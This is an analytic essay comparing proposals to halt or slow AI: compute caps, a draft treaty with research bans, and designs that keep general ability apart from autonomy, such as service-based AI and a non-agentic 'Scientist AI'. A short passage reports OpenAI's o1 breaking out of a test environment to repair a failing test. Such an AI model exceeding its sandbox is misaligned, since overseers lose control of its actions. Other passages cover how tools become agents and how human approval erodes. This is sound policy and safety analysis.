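Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the compute behind any AI output, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a system. Developers would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. If a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, the small model's total includes the compute that trained the large one. No model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP when he wrote in March 2025.

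The other detailed proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

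| Limit or model | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 10²² |
| MIRI draft: limit on further training of existing models | 10²³ |
| MIRI draft: limit on new training runs | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Aguirre: registration begins | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre: limit | 10²⁷ |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI limit, according to Scher and colleagues. Under the draft, people could keep using these models, partly because developers have published many of them and no government could recall them.

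The MIRI team calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP, two years to reach 10²⁴ and 2,000 years to reach 10²⁷. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could reach 10²⁷ in four months.

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand because they serve different purposes. Aguirre uses his as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing for weaker systems. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. The MIRI team wants to stop before AI can automate AI research. Nobody knows how much compute that takes, so the team chose a level at which it considers models harmless and left a margin for better methods. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's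 abilities before training it.

Even the lower cap would leave room for much narrow AI, so people would mainly give up better general-purpose models. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The MIRI draft also allows exemptions for larger runs in fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

### How a fixed cap loses its force

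A cap counts operations, while developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each one. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g every year, the same number of operations is worth g^t times as much after t years. The gain reaches a thousandfold after

t = ln 1000 / ln g

years. At that point, a developer who has always obeyed the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ could train a model as capable as one that would take 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's limit, with today's methods.

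The length of time depends on g, and estimates of g vary by a factor of twenty. The usual figure is 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that the MIRI team adopts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this rate with a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei and about 3 from researchers who used the falling prices of openly available models.

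Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly, a method it calls quite unreliable, and estimates a yearly reduction factor between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60.

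| Yearly gain g | Origin of the figure | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 6.3 |
| 6 | Illustrative, within the range that Epoch AI describes | 3.9 |
| 10 | Median of direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.0 |
| 16 | Low end of the MIRI catch-up estimate, 2023–2025 | 2.5 |
| 60 | High end of the same estimate | 1.7 |

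The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining up to 2023, while the catch-up estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The two also measure different kinds of progress. Frontier progress is how much new methods help a developer who is trying to build the best model yet, while catch-up progress is how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model. Catching up may be easier because the later developer knows the goal is reachable and can learn from the first model's outputs.

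The catch-up figure may also be too high. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and that test questions leak into training data over time. The author agreed that both are important limitations. The reader also objected that later models have had more training in reasoning. The author replied that this is algorithmic progress, but granted that such models may save training compute only by using more compute when they run.

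Both rates matter for a cap, but at different stages. The MIRI limit is below the compute used to train existing models, so developers who obeyed it would at first be catching up. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used four times the permitted compute, and a developer under the cap could match it after 15 months if g is 3 or after six months if g is 16. Developers going beyond the best existing models would have no example to follow, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to how soon they could approach superintelligence under a cap.

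A government could respond by lowering the cap as methods improve, and Aguirre would let an international agency do so. Users would still get equally capable models from the smaller runs, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent. If that limit had to shrink by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

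They also worry about sudden jumps in progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years' progress. A similar invention could undermine a cap with little warning, and so could a method unlike today's neural networks that needed far fewer chips.

### What Article VIII would forbid

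The MIRI draft therefore combines its cap with a restriction on research. Article VIII covers four areas:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required;
- ways of training a model outside monitored facilities, for example on scattered groups of chips, or of evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
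- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort this research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general cognitive abilities. Under the article, the parties encourage such work, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

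Every member state would send a representative to the Research Controls division, which could redraw the boundaries in response to new findings or requests from researchers. In an emergency, the Director-General of its parent body, the Coalition Technical Body, could change them immediately for up to thirty days, after which the change would need the Executive Council's approval. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions, so these two governments would control the limits on researchers in countries such as India and France.

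The draft's article restricts only methods that would help "significantly" or "dramatically", but in its notes, the MIRI team calls for a prohibition on all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A 10% gain in training efficiency is hardly dramatic, yet twelve such gains multiply to a factor of 3.1, about a typical year's progress. An office that allowed every small improvement could therefore miss much of what it exists to stop, while one that followed the notes would forbid a great deal of ordinary machine learning research.

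An official also cannot always tell from a research project's purpose what it will lead to. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which looks like the kind of specific application the article encourages. To know to stop this work, the official would have had to foresee the transformer's effect on general-purpose models.

Another part of the draft partly makes up for this by limiting any training run above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Someone might still discover a better method, but no developer could legally use it at that scale until the technical body approved it. Officials would judge a finished method, so they wouldn't have to predict where research will lead. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the rule will do negligible damage outside AI but accept that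 it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

### Where algorithmic progress comes from

If researchers needed large amounts of compute to discover better methods, a cap would also slow their research, and a separate ban on that research would matter less. Gundlach and colleagues investigated what produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers began with a small transformer, reversed improvements one at a time, such as newer ways of adjusting the network's numbers during training, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Including other studies'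 estimates for changes they did not test, the total was less than 100, a small fraction of 22,000.

The team then tested whether some improvements help more in larger training runs. It trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, in a range of sizes. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, which corresponds to a larger b in the scaling law. Its advantage therefore grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of error to 29 at a lower one. The researchers extrapolate a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assign to 2023 based on the trend among notable models. The most powerful models of that year used far more.

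Another improvement of this kind, a factor of 3.7, came from the discovery that developers should increase the size of the network and the amount of text in equal proportion. Smaller improvements that work equally well at any size bring the total to a factor of 3,360. The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms.

Developers' compute budgets grew by about a factor of 4 each year over much of this period. Some of what looked like steady invention may have been a few old inventions yielding larger gains as budgets grew, and a cap would end that growth. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms gave a gain of perhaps a factor of 20 over ten years for a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is a factor of about 1.35 a year, at which a thousandfold gain takes 23 years. The MIRI cap is a hundred million times higher, so the figure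 doesn't carry over directly, but it shows how far g might fall once compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The result depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Small errors in b would change the exact factors substantially, and the analysis stops at 2023. It also does not show whether a cap would prevent the next invention on the scale of the transformer.

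*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it takes to invent new methods. Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in developing two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then added up the compute used in the published experiments from the papers that introduced them. The total for the transformer was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. The MIRI limit for a single run is 25,000 times as much. A quarter of the improvements needed hardly any training compute because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, though some of these needed many chips for a short time.

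Barnett then asked whether researchers could still have developed the 36 algorithmic innovations under strict limits on compute. They could have developed about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half with only eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His limits are also stricter than those in the two proposals. He imagines a cap on all the computing a researcher does in a given period, whereas the main limits in both proposals apply to a single model or training run. A company could obey the MIRI cap and still run thousands of experiments below it.

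He may underestimate the compute that invention takes, because papers rarely report failed experiments and developers often test an idea at much larger scale before they trust it. The compute used to develop new improvements has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, excluding improvements that need hardly any, and caps of that size might begin to affect research. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and look for improvements that need little compute to find.

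The two studies are compatible. A small team can often find a new method with little compute, but the method may show its full value only in much larger training runs. A cap would therefore leave most of the search for new methods unaffected while reducing what developers gain from them. It could also keep researchers from recognising a method that excels only in large training runs, because it would look mediocre in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, though the transformer was already clearly better than its predecessor in their small experiments.

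### Whether a cap needs a research ban

Scher and colleagues argue for a ban because AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so if a government restricts only one, AI can still improve through the other. Aguirre would forbid some development that he considers dangerous in itself, such as AI that improves itself autonomously, but would respond to ordinary algorithmic progress by lowering the compute cap.

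Some of the MIRI researchers had earlier considered a plan that might work without restricting research: a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared this moratorium with other ways to halt AI. They wrote that, with the moratorium in place, restrictions on existing chips and on algorithmic research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". Stopping chip production is a much stronger measure than a training cap. Another plan in the same paper, for governments that act only after serious harm, includes a research ban. The MIRI draft, which appeared four months later and lets chip production continue, treats such a ban as essential.

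A delay of decades is a bold estimate, even for a moratorium. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the existing chips would provide 59,000 times as much effective compute after ten years. The delay could last for decades only if dangerous AI needs more compute than that, or if algorithmic progress slows sharply once the supply of chips stops growing. The results of Gundlach and colleagues make a slowdown plausible, but Barnett's make a sharp one doubtful. The plan also depends on an early start. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold within two years, and 17 months of that period have passed.

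A cap without a research ban could also end in a sudden jump in capability, because researchers would keep finding better methods while the cap was in force, whether or not anyone used them in a large training run. If g stayed at 3 and a government left the agreement after five years, each operation in its next large run would achieve as much as 243 operations did at the start.

A ban on algorithm research might still fail to stop the progress it is meant to stop. Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. The MIRI draft covers this, at least on paper, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes selecting and generating data. But many people who collect and clean data have no interest in training methods. A publisher that corrects a large archive of textbooks, or a company that pays experts to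 write out solutions, also helps a developer get more from a fixed amount of compute.

A cap alone would probably delay general superintelligence by some years, and by fewer if the catch-up estimates are right. A research ban could extend the delay, but only if officials can apply it to work that is cheap, widely dispersed and often useful for other purposes.

### Reinforcement learning and longer running time

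Both proposals must also address improvements that need no larger pretraining run. Developers can train an existing model further with reinforcement learning or let a finished model work on a problem for longer. Reasoning models combine the two, since reinforcement learning teaches them to work through many steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost considerably more to run. At a threefold yearly gain, that is about two years' progress, which a cap on pretraining alone would not have prevented.

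The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so it has the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for existing models. A developer might try to divide one long programme of reinforcement learning into several runs just below that limit, but each run above 10²² FLOP would still need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse.

Running time is harder to limit. The draft's FLOP thresholds don't apply to a finished model, however long it runs. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP does apply, because it includes the operations a system performs to produce its output. At his maximum speed, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, a system would use up this allowance in 116 days even if its training had used none of it. That is a generous allowance for a single piece of work, and he says he would adjust the limits as appropriate.

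Scher and colleagues wrote that they concentrated on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to help much towards superintelligence just by running. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has changed, since it attributes most of a doubling in the company's pace to the use of AI. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, by more invasive means. If governments adopted the cap today, companies could still use their present models to search for more efficient training methods. The cap would then become less effective faster than the historical rates suggest, unless the halt also covered automated AI research.

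## Keeping general ability apart from autonomy

A cap on training compute applies equally to a weather model and a system that could run a company. Aguirre would regulate the systems below his own cap by what they can do. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three of these properties: autonomy, generality (how wide a range of tasks a system can do and learn) and intelligence (how well it does them). He redefines AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" to match. Developers could still build systems strong in only one or two of the properties, which he calls tool AI.

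### Three properties

People can still intervene when a system lacks generality, autonomy or high intelligence. A narrow system can act only in its own field, a passive one does nothing until someone acts on its answer, and people can usually catch a weak one's mistakes. Aguirre argues that a system with all three could replace people altogether, and that they could no longer count on controlling it.

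By his criteria, a system has strong autonomy if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it handles tasks that nobody trained it for and readily learns new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. The table applies these criteria to systems he mentions. A safety case is a developer's documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.

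| Strong in | Systems as of March 2025 | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Siri | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | AlphaFold, GPT-4, self-driving cars | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | OpenAI's o3, the game-playing program MuZero | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | None | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
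| Any model above the compute cap | None | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Below the compute cap, Aguirre would not ban the combination outright. A developer who could guarantee control would be free to build it. Until regulators can check such guarantees, he would rely on liability. Companies that build or run a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it does, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. He expects these rules to keep most companies away from the combination, so his plan would act as a targeted halt with an exception for provably controllable systems.

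Since March 2025, the narrow systems in the table have stayed roughly where they were, while general-purpose models have moved towards the combination. Aguirre already thought that o3, with tools and suitable software, might work at expert level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences, with limited autonomy. Anthropic says Claude can work alone for more than a day, which meets Aguirre's criterion for strong autonomy. Whether these models match experts across a broad enough range is debatable, since their abilities remain uneven. But a regulator who applied his criteria today would have to consider placing products already on sale in the strictest category below the cap.

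The three properties also tend to rise together, as Aguirre concedes in a note. Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, and it can't recover from a mistake. It then finishes the task with probability pⁿ. Aguirre calculates that a task of 20 steps needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed even half the time. The number of steps at which the odds are even is

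n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which gives 23 steps at 97% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A developer who only made a model more accurate, and never thought about autonomy, could therefore lengthen the tasks it can do alone by a factor of 30.

### Broad ability from bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out one way to get general ability without combining it with autonomy. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people want tasks done, and that general ability can come from a large collection of services that each do one kind of task. He calls this comprehensive AI services.

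His standard example is translation. A superb translation system would need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job ends when the translation is finished. If developers optimise the system for quality and low cost, any computation used for something else counts as waste. When no existing service covers a task, other services interpret the customer's request, ask for clarification, then build and test a new system. The result is a stable product that does not keep changing itself.

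The same approach could work for a goal as broad as curing cancer. Drexler would divide the work among separate systems, because a single agent might steal resources or experiment on people. These systems would model biology, develop techniques, carry out experiments and compare research proposals, and people would decide on funding, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. He notes that law and professional ethics already require human oversight at many of these points.

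An earlier report, Drexler (2015), *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, describes how developers might make superhuman specialists. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest adequate description of a system. The method starts with an AI that can already design better AI, and proceeds in stages:

1. Developers have this AI write the smallest system that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught. Vocabulary, history and plans about the outside world take up space and aren't needed for learning, so the process tends to remove them.
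2. They teach copies of this nearly empty learner one subject each, such as aerodynamics, and record everything they put in.
3. They can shrink each specialist again, keeping only what its task needs, which may include removing its ability to learn.
4. They reset each specialist to the same starting state before every job, so that it accumulates nothing from one job to the next.
5. They connect the specialists into a larger system.

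For engineering, the larger system takes a conversation and sketches from a user. One specialist turns these into a formal specification. Others generate candidate designs, test them in simulation and score them, while a curator stores good designs in a catalogue for later jobs. Another specialist presents and explains the results to the user, who can accept them or change the requirements. The system can learn from experience through the catalogue, but only about engineering.

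Drexler warns that these techniques alone can't ensure safety, because a system made of safe components can still be risky. Planning a circuit and planning a political strategy both involve finding means to an end, and he sees no sharp break between them. He says anyone able to provide comprehensive services could use those services to build superintelligent agents. He hopes people would by then have superhuman security services to contain such agents.

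A targeted halt on automated AI research would ban much of what Drexler's plan needs. The services include AI research and development, which he expects to become largely automatic and very fast, and distillation requires an AI on the threshold of rapid self-improvement. Separating ability from autonomy is therefore at least as much an alternative to the halt as an addition to it.

Companies have also developed AI in a different order from the one his plan assumes. They first trained single models that translate, write software and give medical advice, then adapted them to particular jobs, rather than assembling general ability from specialist systems. These models can still provide bounded services, but each service runs on a model that could do many other things.

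### An AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, prefers a single system with broad ability but no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations without acting in it. Its training would not reward it for imitating or pleasing people.

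The inputs are data and a question. One part of the system, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. The other part, the inference machine, works out what the theories imply for the question. In principle it weighs all of them:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

The output is a probability, which matters most when theories disagree about danger. Say a laboratory wants to know whether an experiment will cause a leak. The risk is 1% under a theory that has a 90% probability of being right, and 60% under a rival theory that has a 10% probability. A system that used only the leading theory would report 1%, but weighting both theories by their probabilities gives 6.9%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using these estimates as a guardrail that would block another AI agent's action if the probability of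 harm exceeds a limit.

No computer can list every possible theory, so a real system would have to approximate the sum over theories with a neural network. Its probabilities would be only as good as that approximation. The 2025 paper set out a research plan but did not present a working system. In June of that year, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build one.

Even a perfect predictor would affect the world through the people who use it. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses the example of navigation apps. They only suggest routes, but so many drivers follow the suggestions that the apps change the traffic they predict, sometimes for the worse. A guardrail also doesn't remove autonomy from the agent it monitors. If companies used Scientist AI mainly as a guardrail, it would make agents safer to sell, which may be valuable but would hardly halt their development.

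### Branwen's case for agents

Drexler argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value once services could do the same work. Branwen thinks agents are more useful to customers than tools and also become more intelligent.

The first advantage follows from what customers want. A traveller wants to be at the destination, and a list of routes is only a means to that. Each time a person has to read, approve and carry out an answer, the person also slows the work down. If people take a share h of the time for a job, and AI becomes s times faster at the rest, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

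1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people account for half the time a task takes, AI can at most double the speed, however good it becomes. That limit would be a severe disadvantage in high-frequency trading, the example Branwen uses.

Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the humans mainly prepared openings. Someone who only approves an AI's decisions loses the skill to judge them, so human approval can become a formality long before anyone abolishes it.

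Branwen's argument about intelligence is less obvious. He holds that a system learns and computes better when it can choose what to do, and he finds such choices at every level of AI. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to work on a problem and, during training, which examples to study. Developers can let algorithms choose the network's design, and a system that acts in an environment can try things that no existing dataset contains.

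A system that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to locate a boundary between 0 and 1, and each example shows only whether one point lies above or below the boundary. With random points, it needs about 1/ε examples to locate the boundary to within ε. If it can pick the midpoint of the remaining range each time, it needs about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is about ten examples instead of roughly a thousand.

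Acting matters even more when successes are rare. A collection of random robot-arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, so a system that could only study it would never learn what works. A system that controls the arm can repeat and refine its best attempt. AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind built before AlphaZero, first learned to predict human moves and reached professional strength, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

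Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose not to act and do what a tool would do, so it matches the tool where acting doesn't help and can beat it where acting does. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also doesn't cover safety, since an agent that can choose not to act may still act.

In the argument about learning, Branwen uses the word "action" for very different things. A network that gives more weight to part of a sentence is making a choice in Branwen's sense, but that choice is harmless, and a law against such choices would ban nearly all modern AI, including AlphaFold. Language models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting fixed text, without acting on the outside world. Their recent gains in reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning, much as Branwen's argument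 would suggest, but a model can practise mathematics and programming in a closed environment. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of trial and error without letting a system act on the world, though this training may also teach it how to act there.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

Branwen quotes an older distinction by Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and displays the result, while an agent does the same calculation and then takes the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could set the last step to "display", but they could just as easily set it to "execute".

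Take a model that only answers questions, and a librarian who wants to cut the cost of journals by a tenth without losing any title that readers use. A programmer writes a short program that works as follows:

1. The program sends the model the goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available commands, such as reading usage figures, sending an email or cancelling a subscription. It asks which command should come next.
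2. The model answers with a command.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The program returns to the first step, and stops when the model answers that the goal has been met.

If M is the model, g the goal and hₜ the record after t steps, the action at each step is

aₜ = M(g, hₜ)

and the program then adds aₜ and its result to the record. M is the same function as before, and it still turns one text into another. But the library now has a system that negotiates with publishers for weeks. If a publisher offers a lower price in return for a five-year contract, the model has to decide whether to accept, although no one at the library foresaw the question.

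Scientist AI would also fit into this loop. A programmer could ask it how likely each available command is to achieve the goal, then carry out the most promising one. Its designers can't prevent a user from supplying a goal, even if they leave goals out of the model.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that the model might propose the loop itself. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan usually wants it to make good use of every available resource, and the most capable one may be the AI. The best plan could then be to put the AI in charge, and the model could propose this simply by answering the question competently, without any hidden desire for power.

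Models trained for hard tasks may also go beyond the steps that a programmer intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of a test environment to repair a test that wasn't working. It argues that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wishing for one, because training AIs to be effective tends to make them more driven. Text prediction alone can produce some of this behavior, because the text was written by people, who pursue goals. Branwen had considered the danger mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

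### Three replies

Aguirre's answer to the commercial argument is that governments often make companies accept slower or more expensive methods. He cites aviation and medicines, where regulators demand evidence of safety before a product reaches the public, and strict liability for transporting explosives. If a company had to bear the full cost of an agent's mistakes, a tool that took twice as long might be cheaper. Because this reply depends on incentives, it can succeed even if Branwen is right that agents perform better, but only among people the law reaches.

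Drexler thinks the incentive to give AI control is weaker than it looks for the most important decisions. He expects AI to take control in missile defence and trading, where speed is vital, but strategy leaves more time. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders can choose among them without losing much. They can even decide in advance how to respond quickly to an attack, as the United States does in its nuclear strategy. He expects leaders to keep this authority because they would gain little by giving it up. That is plausible for heads of government, but less so for companies that make thousands of routine decisions a day, where agents are easiest to sell.

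A second reply is that autonomy depends on how developers train a system, so the question is whether they can train a general system without it. Aguirre suggests "myopic" models with little ability to plan ahead, or models that avoid questions about what to do. Developers could also reward a model for each short answer and never for the outcome of a long project. The loop would still run with such a model, but it would fail more often at long tasks. These limits would also make the model worse at answering questions. A model that can't plan several steps ahead will be poor at designing experiments, and one that won't discuss actions can't tell a doctor which treatment to try.

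The remaining reply is to build human approval into the system. Aguirre favours composite systems of several AI components and ordinary software that work together in ways people can follow. No single component would come close to AGI, and people would make the key decisions. If a component does act alone, its developer would have to state and justify the probability of a dangerous failure. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help extend such proofs to the software around a model and eventually to models themselves, a project he calls very ambitious.

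In the library, the librarian would have to approve each command before the program carries it out. This is clearly feasible, but the incentive to drop approval grows as the model improves. Suppose the task takes 40 steps, and each step takes the model one minute and the librarian four. The job then takes 200 minutes with approval and 40 without, so removing the librarian makes it five times as fast. If a later model is ten times faster, the job takes 164 minutes with approval and 4 without, which is 41 times as fast. A library could still require approval, and limiting it to emails and cancellations would save most of the time. But the librarian would be relying on the AI's account of each choice, which Branwen points out may leave out an important drawback.

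The replies about training and approval show that a developer who wants to build a tool can do so, with some loss of performance. They give no reason to expect that developers will want to. Whether they do depends on law, or on customers who value control more than speed.

### Whether research on autonomy can stop

A government can't stop people from inventing the loop, because the idea is public, the program is short, and anyone with a capable model can write it. In March 2025 Aguirre estimated a 90% chance that developers would bring AI agency to human level by combining existing models with known techniques, a 5% chance that they would do it by scaling alone, and a 5% chance that they would need new techniques. If he was right, autonomy needed separate work, as a targeted halt requires, but little of that work depended on new scientific discoveries.

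Training for long tasks is a better target. A developer has to collect or build tasks that take hours, give a model the tools to attempt them, and reward it for the result, which usually takes a lot of compute. Few companies do this at the frontier, and an inspector with access to the training tasks could recognise much of it. A government could also require companies that run models for customers to limit how long an agent works unattended, or to make it get approval before it spends money or changes other people's systems. These rules wouldn't bind someone who runs a freely available model on their own computers.

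Both measures would restrict what the leading laboratories most want to improve and sell. Aguirre noted in early 2025 that the large companies were putting vast resources into autonomous AI and had informally named 2025 "the year of the agent". *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to demand from users. A halt on automated AI research could leave most of a company's products alone, but a halt on autonomy would remove some of its main ones. It would also affect coding assistants, which have to edit a program, run it and respond to the errors. Drafters could exempt short tasks by setting a limit in hours or steps, but a company could then divide a long project into permitted pieces and connect them with ordinary software.

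Stopping work on agents while general ability keeps growing is also risky. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers banning agents while supporting language models as useful tools, but doubts that the ban would last, because researchers love making things. If it failed after several years, people could connect much stronger models to the same simple loop, and society would have had little practice with weaker agents. The post suggests that it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down the models that plan for them. That conclusion is drastic and assumes that agents will come in any case. But the concern applies even if a ban holds for a while, since more reliable models can do longer tasks even if nobody trains them to.

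A further difficulty is that Aguirre's criteria, applied as written, would classify the best general-purpose models as autonomous, whatever their makers intended. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it perform long tasks, and as passive only if it would remain passive under modest modification. The librarian's program is a modest modification. When Aguirre wrote, GPT-4 could count as passive because it was too unreliable to get far in such a loop. A model that can work alone for a day can't count as passive, even if its developer sells it only as a chatbot. To keep the best models as tools, a government would have to limit their general ability as well, or accept that the separation depends on how people are allowed to use them.

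## What AI could achieve without general superintelligence

If a government limited the general ability of models so that they remained tools, it would also limit what they can do for people. Campaigners for a halt expect this loss to be small. People who agree usually believe at least one of three things: that narrow AI already outperforms humans at valuable scientific tasks, that we have barely begun to use the general-purpose models we have, or that companies would put the money they now spend on superintelligence into applications.

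### Narrow AI in science

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. The program first collects similar chains from other species. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate how all the positions lie relative to one another, revises the estimates several times, and then predicts where the atoms are and how accurate each part of the prediction is likely to be.

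Google DeepMind entered the second version of AlphaFold in a blind contest in 2020, where the organisers compared predictions with laboratory results they had held back. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. By 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. To turn a predicted shape into a medicine, researchers still have to find out whether blocking the protein helps patients, design a molecule that blocks it, and test whether the molecule is safe.

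Weather forecasting also depends on people and instruments. Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics for the whole atmosphere. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

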